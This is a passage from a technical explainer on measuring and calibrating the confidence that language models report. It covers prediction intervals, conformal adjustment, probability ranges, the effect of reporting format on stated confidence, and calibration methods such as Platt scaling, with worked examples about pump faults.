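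If F is right, such an interval contains the true value with probability β(1 − α). With β = 0.65, this is about 59% for a 90% interval and 64% for a 99% interval. GPT-4o mini's coverage was similarly flat, at 63%, 59% and 64% for nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The theory also implies that the gap between nominal and actual coverage grows with the nominal level. Qin and Andriushchenko found this in three larger models, but other explanations could also account for it.

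If the theory is right, asking many times should help. A 90% interval would run from the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds to the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that these endpoints approach the correct percentiles of F as the number of responses grows, whatever the value of β, but more responses cannot fix errors in F itself.

GPT-4o mini's token probabilities offer some support for the theory. Intervals built from its probabilities for whole-number answers contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the same three levels, so its distribution seems wider than the intervals it writes. But the model gave those answers without written reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

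### Reading quantiles from a model's internal states

Measuring a model's distribution over numbers by sampling takes a lot of computation, because each number takes several tokens and a good estimate needs many samples. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tried to predict the distribution from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing the input. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers, drew 100 samples of the next number for each, and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the hidden states. The probe first predicts the order of magnitude and then the value at that scale.

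On new synthetic sequences, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real data, coverage was 88.5% when the probe had trained on other sequences from the same collections, 82.1% on collections it had not seen, and 67.7% when it had trained only on synthetic data.

These figures measure how well the probe describes the model's own answers, not how often its intervals contain the true next number. If the model is overconfident, an accurate probe will reproduce that overconfidence. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a new probe for each model.

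### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment corrects intervals using past cases with known outcomes. It treats the model as a black box, so it works whether the intervals come from a prompt, repeated samples or a probe. For example, a plant could use 19 past 90% intervals and the temperatures that followed to correct a new interval.

1. For each past case, calculate how far the true value y lay outside the interval: s = max(L − y, y − U). An interval of 60 to 70 °C and a temperature of 73 °C give s = 3. A temperature of 66 °C gives −4, because the value is 4 degrees inside the nearest end.
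2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of past cases. Here k = 0.9 × 20 = 18.
4. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that score. If the 18th score is 6, the interval of 60 to 70 °C becomes 54 to 76 °C. A negative score would narrow it.

The method assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The adjusted interval contains the true value if that rank is 18 or lower, which happens with a probability of at least 90%. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past cases, because with fewer there is no score in position k.

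Exchangeability fails if the plant installs a different kind of pump, if the developer updates the model, or if the plant calibrates on winter temperatures and uses the result in summer. The adjusted interval doesn't show that such a change has happened, so the plant has to keep checking coverage.

Epstein and colleagues calibrated on 500 questions and tested on 500 others. Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the nominal level for every model. For the 99% intervals, they report a 54% cut in the Winkler score, which matches GPT-4o mini's result, but the average score of the three models fell by 59%. For the 90% intervals, that average fell by only 25%, partly because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large at the 99% level.

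The method guarantees coverage only on average across cases. If four fifths of the forecasts are routine and their intervals always contain the true value, the intervals for the other fifth could contain it only half the time and overall coverage would still be 90%. Coverage also varies with the past cases available for calibration. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), which applied the method to sets of answers rather than intervals, coverage from a single calibration split ranged from about 86% to 94% for a target of 90%.

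Adding the same margin to every interval also loses some of the information in the widths. With a margin of 6 °C on each side, an interval of 64 to 66 °C becomes seven times as wide, while one of 50 to 80 °C becomes only 1.4 times as wide. Hobor and colleagues instead divide each past error by the width of the stated interval, so that the correction multiplies the width. If the multiplier is 2.2, the two intervals become 4.4 and 66 °C wide. This approach brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset.

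### Intervals for AI judges

Conformal methods can also provide intervals for AI judges, which are language models that rate text. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such methods on ratings from 1 to 5. Each method used the judge's token scores for the possible ratings to predict a range meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time.

The amount of past data seems to matter a great deal. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and 800 ratings for calibration, one of the better methods produced intervals for the fluency of summaries that averaged 0.92 points wide and had 89.4% coverage. For one reasoning task, with about 100 ratings for calibration, the intervals averaged 2.96 points wide and had 85.9% coverage. On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval nearly 3 points wide gives little information about the quality of the text.

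Sheng and colleagues then moved the endpoints to possible ratings, for example from 2.2–3.9 to 2–4. This raised coverage on the reasoning task to 89.5% with almost no change in average width.

The midpoint of the interval was often a better estimate than the judge's own rating. For fluency, using the midpoint reduced GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. This is probably because the intervals come from a comparison with human ratings, so they correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous.

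### From an interval to the probability of an event

If a 90% interval of 60 to 70 °C is reliable, the probability of exceeding 85 °C is at most 10%, or at most 5% if the model leaves equal probability on each side of the interval. A more precise figure requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

For a normal distribution, the mean m and standard deviation s follow from the endpoints of a 90% interval, because 5% of the distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean:

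m = (L + U)/2

s = (U − L)/(2 × 1.645)

P(X > t) = 1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

Here X is the unknown temperature, t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The pump interval gives m = 65 and s = 3.04. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes fitting a normal distribution to an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles in this way, then showing the expert the resulting curve so they can revise their answers.

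The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also symmetrical and bell-shaped, but it makes extreme values much more likely. Its 95th percentile is 2.353 units from the centre, so fitting it to the same interval gives a scale of 5/2.353 = 2.12. The table shows the probability that the temperature passes various thresholds under each distribution.

| Threshold | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
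| 68 °C | 16% | 13% |
| 70 °C | 5% | 5% |
| 75 °C | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 85 °C | About 1 in 40 billion | 0.13%, or about 1 in 800 |

Both curves have the same 90% interval, so the interval gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice makes little difference inside the interval or at its edge, but at 85 °C the results differ by a factor of about 50 million. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) illustrates the same problem with three curves that match an expert's median and quartiles exactly but have very different tails.

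One reason to prefer the heavier tails is that the normal calculation treats the standard deviation of 3.04 as known. If it is uncertain, we have to average over normal curves of different widths, and the wide ones make extreme values more likely. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) shows that, under a suitable assumption about that uncertainty, the average is a Student t distribution.

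The result also depends on how often the model's intervals contain the true value. Suppose its 90% intervals do so only 75% of the time, as GPT-5.4's did in the news forecasts, and miss equally often on each side. The endpoints are then the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, which are 1.15 standard deviations from the mean, so s is 4.35 instead of 3.04. Under the normal distribution, the probability of passing 75 °C rises from 0.05% to 1.1%, a larger change than switching to the Student t makes.

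An interval whose coverage has been checked can therefore give a reasonable estimate of the probability of passing a threshold near either end. For a remote threshold such as 85 °C, the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution. It would be better to ask the model about the target event directly and compare its answers with past outcomes.

### What a probability range means

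A model might report that the probability of a fault is between 0.4 and 0.8. The theory of imprecise probability represents this range as a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, as *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) sets out. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 for a fault implies a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for no fault.

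A model with this range would pay any price below 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a fault, and would sell the ticket at any price above 80 cents. Between those prices, it is not committed to buying or selling. The range does not imply that 0.6 is more plausible than 0.45, or that belief is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8.

The outcome for one pump can't show that the range is wrong, but outcomes for many pumps can. If the model gives the same range to 1,000 pumps and only 200 turn out to be faulty, a lower bound well above 0.2 was too high. A range from 0 to 1 always passes this test but conveys no information, so width matters here as it does for prediction intervals.

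Probability ranges can distinguish not knowing the odds from knowing that they are even. Someone who knows that a coin is fair would give heads a probability of exactly 0.5, while someone who knows nothing about the coin could give a range from 0 to 1. If both had to give a single number, both might say 0.5.

### Eliciting ranges from language models

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for two numbers per answer: the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. If the lower probabilities of all the answers add up to more than 1, no probability distribution can satisfy them all, so the program asks again. Another way to get a range is to collect single probabilities from several models or runs and use the lowest and highest.

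Yang and colleagues turn the ranges for a question into one uncertainty score by subtracting the sum of the lower probabilities from 1. If the lower probabilities are 0.4 for "fault" and 0.2 for "no fault", the score is 0.4, which is also the width of each range. If a model gives exactly 0.5 to each answer, the score is 0, because the probabilities are not in doubt.

They first tested whether the ranges respond to missing knowledge rather than to ambiguity in the question. GPT-5-mini had to infer from examples a rule for scrambling words. Random letters in the examples were in lower case, so several versions of an answer could be right. As the share of lower-case letters rose, so did the model's ordinary stated uncertainty, but the score from the ranges barely changed. When the model saw more examples, the score from the ranges and the model's errors both fell, but its ordinary stated uncertainty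 stayed high.

Yang and colleagues measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones on real questions with one right answer. The table gives the AUROC.

| Questions | GPT-5, single confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

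Asking for a range helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three sets but made almost no difference for GPT-5. These results concern only ranking, so they do not show that events with a range of 0.4 to 0.8 happen between 40% and 80% of the time. Developers would need evidence of this before using the endpoints as probabilities in a pipeline.

### Ranges from several versions of one model

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) came closer to testing this in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for the same language model, each with different training settings and a different random sample of the training data. An answer's range ran from the lowest to the highest probability that the five versions of the model gave it.

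The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it can't rule out. With only two possible answers, it commits when one has a lower probability above 0.5. If the range for a fault were 0.4 to 0.8, it would therefore return both "fault" and "no fault".

On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, and 89–98% of those answers were right. Manchingal and colleagues also grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's range with its accuracy. The range contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups, and most of the misses were in the most confident groups. All five versions share the same underlying model, so they can make the same mistake, which would make the range narrow and wrong.

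### What the midpoint leaves out

Replacing a range of 0.4 to 0.8 with its midpoint, 0.6, makes it look the same as a range of 0.59 to 0.61. Suppose the plant stops a pump when the probability of a fault is above 0.5. Stopping is right for every probability in the narrow range, but in the wide range the right decision depends on which probability is correct, so it may be worth inspecting the pump first. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the plant could stop the pump without an inspection in either case.

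Averaging several models' probabilities can hide disagreement between them. Manchingal and colleagues point out that five versions of a model that each prefer a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability across those answers. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) notes that a set of distributions has no unique measure of its uncertainty.

Midpoints can also fail to add up to 1 when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a computer outage has three possible causes, with ranges of 0.1 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.5. Many distributions fit all three ranges, but the midpoints are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1.

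The midpoint is still a useful summary. Manchingal and colleagues found that it was better calibrated than the average of the five versions on most datasets. If the plant has to decide immediately and can't inspect the pump, it could reasonably use the midpoint of 0.6. A cautious plant might instead use 0.8, the highest fault probability in the model's range. Logging both endpoints leaves that choice to someone who knows the consequences of a missed fault.

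## One model asked in several formats

Researchers put the same questions to one model in several formats to measure how much the format changes the confidence it reports. Suppose one model states that it is 90% sure pump 4 has a fault, and another gives "yes" a token probability of 0.72. If the first model's token probability is 0.70 and the second would state 91% when asked, the models almost agree, and the difference of 18 percentage points between their reports comes from the format.

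Lin, Hilton and Evans made an early comparison of this kind with GPT-3 in 2022. Four larger studies followed in 2025 and 2026, but their rankings of the formats differ. Hedges came first in one and last in another. None of the four tested the largest models of 2026.

### Multiple-choice questions

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four formats on 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were base models, which learn only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, without written reasoning. The formats were:

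- the token probability of the chosen letter, normalised over A, B, C and D
- the agreement share of ten sampled answers
- a stated percentage
- a hedge, with or without five examples in the prompt

To convert the hedges, Terranova and colleagues showed 7 to 10 native speakers of each language 80 hedged answers and asked for the lowest and highest chance of being right that each answer suggested. They fitted a Beta distribution to the replies for each answer. For a new hedge, their program finds the most similar phrases in this collection and averages their distributions. In tests, the program's average for a phrase typically differed from the readers' average by 7.5 percentage points.

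Token probabilities were the best calibrated and the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Sampling agreement came second overall. Hedges were better calibrated than stated percentages, which came last.

Some of the converted hedges and stated percentages were below 25%, which makes no sense for the best of four options. If a model picks C and is 15% sure, the other three options share 85%, so at least one of them has a probability of 28% or more and the model should have picked that one.

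Calibration was better in English than in every other language, though the difference from French could be due to chance. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident answers higher probabilities than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Either way, a table that converts English hedges to probabilities would be a poor guide to a report in Japanese.

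### The same models without answer options

Terranova and colleagues also removed the options and had five instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answer 500 questions per language in free text. Hedges now did slightly better than token probabilities:

| Format | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 0.277 |
| Hedges | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 | 0.251 |

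Neither format is usable as it stands. Using the models' overall accuracy as the probability for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.20, less than half of either score in the table. Both AUROC values are close to 0.5, which is what random scores would give.

The hedges may have had a smaller calibration error only because they convert to lower numbers. Only about a quarter of the models' answers were right. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 0.81 with token probabilities and 0.74 with hedges. On questions this hard, any format that produces lower numbers has a smaller calibration error.

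The token score had changed too. For multiple-choice questions it was the probability of one letter, but for free text it was the average probability of all the tokens in the answer. Terranova and colleagues think this average mostly reflects how fluent the text is.

### Eighty models on one benchmark

The largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A single prompt asked for a short analysis with hedges where appropriate, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. All three scores came from the same response, so differences between answers can't explain the results. Averaged over all the models, hedges were about 10% better than the next best format in both calibration and ranking.

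The average hides a large difference between strong and weak models. In this selection, the dashes mark a model without valid token probabilities:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, tokens | ECE, stated | ECE, hedges | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, stated | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.785 | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
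| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.846 | – | 0.055 | 0.094 | – | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.263 | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.175 | 0.694 | 0.782 | 0.298 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.754 |

For the four stronger models, the best-calibrated format was either token probabilities or stated percentages. Hedges were much better calibrated than the other formats only for the two weak models. The ranking of formats is a poor guide to current models because it depends so much on those two, and because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

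The best format also depends on the metric. GPT-4.1's token probabilities had the smallest calibration error of its three formats, so they suit someone who wants to use the numbers unchanged. But they were the worst at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, so either of the other two formats would be better for deciding which answers to check first.

The token score in this study was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, including the analysis, so doubt about the answer letter barely lowered it. Its low AUROC therefore doesn't contradict the high AUROC that Terranova and colleagues found for the probability of the letter alone.

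### Why weak models seem to hedge well

Gemma 3 1B got 82.5% of its answers wrong, so it would be surprising if it signalled its errors as well as GPT-4.1. Tao, Dong and colleagues offer an explanation for its scores. Small models often followed the instructions poorly or left out any sign of uncertainty. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that converted hedges to numbers, tended to give such responses low confidence. These responses were also usually wrong, so the scores ranked the answers well even though the small model hadn't expressed any doubt.

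The judge's own knowledge may have contributed. It saw the question along with the response, and it could answer 79% of the questions correctly itself. The prompt told it to consider only the wording, but Belem and colleagues found that language models assign lower numbers to the same hedge when the statement is false. Tao, Dong and colleagues tested how their judge reads hedges, but the test could not have revealed this bias because it used statements the judge had no way to check, such as whether someone's cousin has a vegetable garden.

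The researchers also had to drop an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score.

For the Qwen3 models, they also measured sampling agreement, the share of ten further answers that matched the original one. The table gives the calibration error of each format for three sizes of the model:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Stated | Tokens | Hedges | Agreement |
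|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.334 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.226 |
| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.082 |

Agreement had the smallest error at every size. With the largest model, it also had the best AUROC, 0.817, compared with 0.705 for hedges. But it needs ten extra answers, while the other formats need only one.

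These figures also show roughly how much the format alone can change a model's average confidence. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their calibration error. For the smallest model, this is about 0.91 for stated percentages, 0.83 for token probabilities and 0.60 for hedges, all from the same responses. For the model with 8 billion parameters, it is 0.91, 0.95 and 0.89. A gap of 30 points between two small models could therefore come entirely from the format, but a gap that large between two bigger models probably has another cause.

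### Free-text questions and fixed word lists

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, not its token probabilities. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which all reasoned before answering. The table averages the results over the four models and three sets of free-text questions:

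| Format | ECE, one answer | ECE, five answers | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage for one answer | 0.235 | 0.121 | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| Percentages for two candidate answers | 0.210 | 0.119 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, adding up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.086 | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| Hedge | 0.254 | 0.146 | 0.698 | 0.790 |

Hedges came last on every measure, but they were only slightly worse than a plain percentage. The three ways of asking for numbers differed much more from each other. The best one has the model spread its probability over several answers and "none of the above", for example 0.62 for Paris, 0.18 for London, 0.05 for Berlin and 0.15 for none of them. Wang and Zhang suggest that this makes the model compare alternatives and gives it an option for its remaining doubt. So two models that both state percentages may be using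 different formats if their prompts differ.

Averaging confidence over five sampled answers helped every format overall, but not always. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the questions about a given passage correctly, and its plain percentages had a calibration error of only 0.010. Averaging over five samples raised the error to 0.108, and spreading probability over several candidate answers raised it to 0.103. Both techniques tend to lower confidence, which makes calibration worse when high confidence is justified. On a harder set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-4B was right only about a quarter of the time, and spreading probability cut its calibration error from 0.643 to 0.198.

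### Why the rankings conflict

Question difficulty accounts for part of the conflict. When models are overconfident, the format with the lowest confidence numbers tends to have the lowest calibration error, and hedges often convert to lower numbers than the percentages models state. Hedges therefore have an advantage with weak models and on hard questions.

AUROC doesn't have this problem, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Hedges and stated percentages have similar AUROCs. For the four stronger models in the table from Tao, Dong and colleagues, the differences are at most 0.035, and some favor hedges while others favor percentages. In the tests by Wang and Zhang, plain percentages were ahead by 0.024. This is not much evidence that either format is better in general.

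The way each study converted hedges is probably another cause. Wang and Zhang used a fixed list that pairs expressions with numbers, Terranova and colleagues used readers' distributions, and Tao, Dong and colleagues used a language model given the whole response. A model can take account of an analysis that wavers between two options, which is lost with a fixed list because it uses only the hedge. Changing the conversion alone can make a large difference, as it did when Duan and colleagues replaced a human table with scores fitted to GPT-4o.

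None of the three studies used both a fixed list and a judge to convert the same answers, so it is unclear how much of the conflict comes from the conversion rather than the task. For multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered without reasoning, the evidence best supports using the probability of the answer token, although that evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. For free text, the evidence favours asking the model for a probability for each of several candidate answers, and sampling more than once if the questions are hard.

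### Whether asking for confidence changes the token probabilities

Collecting a hedge and a token probability from the same response saves a query, but Terranova and colleagues found that it can worsen the probability's calibration. The calibration error of the answer letter's probability averaged 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, and 0.28 when it asked for a letter and a hedge and gave five examples. The model wrote the letter before the hedge, so the prompt must have caused the increase.

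The problem may come more from the examples than from the request for a hedge. One example pairs an easy question about treating allergies with a correct answer hedged "with very little confidence", so a model could learn from it that the hedge doesn't depend on how hard the question is.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of asking for a confidence score. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, some as old as Llama 2 (2023). Their "linguistic confidence" is a number from 0 to 10, not a hedge. For base models, they removed only the request for a score and kept the two examples in the prompt. The calibration error of the token probabilities fell from 0.140 to 0.122 with one prompt and from 0.129 to 0.122 with another, though the second change could be due to chance.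 Instruction-tuned models showed no significant change. Asking for a number therefore seems fairly harmless, but asking for a hedge with examples may not be.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. It worsened the calibration of token probabilities and sampling agreement, though both became better at ranking answers.

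Zhang and colleagues found similar results for token probabilities, which averaged about 0.88 in instruction-tuned models and about 0.6 in base models. The tuned models were no more accurate, and their calibration error was about 0.29, roughly twice that of the base models.

The two studies disagree about whether tuning improves the calibration of stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues found a higher calibration error in tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191), whereas Terranova and colleagues found an improvement with tuning. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave base models two examples of how to report a score, while Terranova and colleagues asked for a percentage without giving examples. Base models often fail to follow a requested format without examples, so some of the improvement that Terranova and colleagues saw may reflect better compliance with the format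 rather than better judgement.

Tao, Dong and colleagues found a third pattern in Qwen3, where further training improved the calibration and ranking of all three formats. Their token score covered the whole response, so it isn't comparable with the letter probabilities in the other two studies.

### Agreement on individual questions

Two formats can have similar averages but differ in which answers they mark as doubtful. Zhang and colleagues correlated stated scores with token probabilities across the questions in each test. The correlation averaged 0.135, a level at which one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

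When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was higher, at 0.48. Most of that correlation came from instruction-tuned models scoring higher than base models on both measures. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation was zero.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a model holds two different beliefs. If it states 9 or 10 for almost every answer, its scores can't follow any other measure closely. In the regressions by Zhang and colleagues, models with more varied scores had higher correlations but also larger gaps between their stated scores and token probabilities.

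A model's confidence can agree across formats even when its answers are wrong. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, the models' stated percentages and token probabilities were fairly strongly correlated, although the models did badly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both measures reflected how familiar a name looked. An overseer should therefore not count a high percentage and a high token probability from one model as two independent findings.

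Irrelevant remarks also changed the stated scores. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, putting a sentence of praise, criticism or nonsense (such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy.") before the task. The average score rose from 8.43 to 8.81 after praise, 8.61 after criticism and 8.65 after nonsense. Each kind of remark also weakened the correlation between stated scores and token probabilities. Telling the models to base their confidence on those probabilities made no significant difference.

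### Confidence-weighted voting

Even poorly calibrated scores can be useful for choosing among a model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, on eight classification tasks. They compared three ways of voting:

| Vote | Weight of each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 | 73.1% |
| Three verbal levels | 3 for "very confident", 2 for "moderately confident", 1 for "uncertain" | 75.3% |
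| Numerical score | 0 to 10, as stated | 78.3% |

Weighting answers by their scores can overturn a majority. If nine answers are "fault", each with a score of 5, and seven are "no fault", each with a score of 8, "no fault" wins by 56 to 45. Weighting can improve accuracy if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones to the same question, even if the scores are not calibrated.

The experiment doesn't establish that numbers are better than words, because the two formats had different weights as well as different labels. An answer scored 0 had no vote, while an "uncertain" one kept a third of the weight of a "very confident" one. The verbal levels also varied little, so most of the 16 votes on a question probably had the same weight. And the prompt for the simple majority didn't ask for confidence, which may have changed the answers. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as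 an illustration and advise testing any such weighting on the task where it will be used.

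## Calibrating each source against its own record

Suppose one model outputs 90% and another outputs "likely", and in the plant's records, a fault followed each of these reports in 70 of 100 cases. The operator can then treat both reports as a 0.70 probability of a fault. A calibrator is a function that makes this conversion from a source's raw reports to probabilities of the target event, and it is fitted on past cases with known outcomes.

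For each past case, the plant needs the raw report and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It first has to convert confidence in an answer into a probability of the event. It also has to convert each prediction interval, after any conformal adjustment, into the probability it implies of passing the threshold.

### Formulas for numerical reports

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling (also called logistic scaling) and beta calibration all work with log-odds. If c is the raw report, let L = ln(c/(1 − c)), and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. The formulas are:

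- Temperature scaling: p = σ(L/T)
- Platt scaling: p = σ(aL + b)
- Beta calibration: p = σ(a ln c − b ln(1 − c) + d)

Fitting usually means choosing the values of T, a, b and d that minimise the cross-entropy loss over the past cases.

With T = 2, temperature scaling turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.05 into 0.19. It suits a source whose reports are equally too extreme in both directions. But it cannot move a report across 0.5, so it fails for a model that is confident and usually wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, reports that Gemma 3 1B got only 25.5% of a set of school science questions right. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.030.

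Platt scaling works there because b shifts every report up or down, which also corrects a source that raises too many alarms. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, a report of 0.95 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.51. Platt scaling is a sensible default. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that, in tests on code revision by language models, more flexible methods changed the calibration error by at most 0.03, while temperature scaling could raise it by 0.19.

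Beta calibration suits a source that exaggerates at only one end of the probability scale. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0, it lowers 0.99 to 0.91 but leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. If a and b are equal, beta calibration reduces to Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula and assumes only that a higher report should never get a lower probability. Suppose faults followed 7 of 10 reports of 0.6, 5 of 10 reports of 0.7 and 8 of 10 reports of 0.8. Faults were less frequent at 0.7 than at 0.6, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both 12/20 = 0.6, while 0.8 stays at 0.8. It suits large records in which the outcome becomes more frequent as the reports rise, but irregularly. Merging also discards detail. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

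Isotonic regression can also return exactly 0 or 1, and models often state 100%. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so one such report would outweigh every other source in a pool. The usual remedy is to cap the values. For example, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) limits raw reports to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 before Platt scaling.

### Why each combination needs its own calibrator

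Sharing one calibrator among several sources requires less data but can make calibration worse. Khan and Misri studied Laya, a model that picks one of several listed options and gives each a probability. Its overall calibration error was only 0.073, but it was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the overall error to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections.

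Shen found that using a single temperature for several models and two tasks left an average calibration error of 0.157. Using one for each task reduced the error to 0.155, and using one for each combination of model and task reduced it to 0.072. Each format needs its own temperature too, since changing the format alone can shift a small model's average confidence by about 30 points.

The number of calibrators grows quickly, but calibrators for the same type of task can share labelled cases. Three models, two formats and four types of task make 24 calibrators. If every model reports on every case in both formats, 200 labelled cases for each type of task, or 800 in total, are enough to give each calibrator 200.

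### Hedges as categories

A hedge has no log-odds to rescale, so the simplest calibrator for hedges is a table with one probability for each word. For rare words, a Beta-binomial update generalizes the method of adding imaginary average answers and also measures how uncertain each probability is.

Let μ be the share of all the model's fault warnings that were followed by a fault. Before looking at a particular hedge, the plant describes its probability by a Beta distribution with parameters mμ and m(1 − μ), which counts as much as m past cases. If faults then follow k of n warnings with that hedge, the new distribution is

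Beta(mμ + k, m(1 − μ) + n − k)

and its mean is (mμ + k)/(m + n).

With μ = 0.7 and m = 10, if faults followed 1 of 4 warnings that said "probable", the probability assigned to that word is (7 + 1)/14 = 0.57, instead of the observed frequency of 0.25. If faults followed 55 of 100 warnings that said "likely", the probability for "likely" is (7 + 55)/110 = 0.56. The two values are nearly the same, but the standard deviation is 0.13 for "probable" and 0.05 for "likely", so the next few cases could change the value for "probable" considerably.

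The best m depends on how much the hedges' true probabilities vary. If their variance around μ is v, then m = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1. Liu, Zong and colleagues found that the accuracies of a model's frequent hedges had a standard deviation of about 12% of their mean within a dataset. At a mean of 0.7, that gives a standard deviation of 0.084 and an m of about 29. A hedge would then need about 29 cases before its own record counted as much as the overall average.

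### How many cases are enough

If a source's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the accuracy observed in n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7, this error is 0.065 with 50 cases and 0.032 with 200. Halving it takes four times as many cases.

Extreme probabilities need more data to support them, and they have the most influence in a pool. If a source made no errors in 50 cases, its long-run error rate could still be about 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That record supports a probability of 0.94, or log-odds of 2.8. To support 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6, the source would need about 300 cases without an error.

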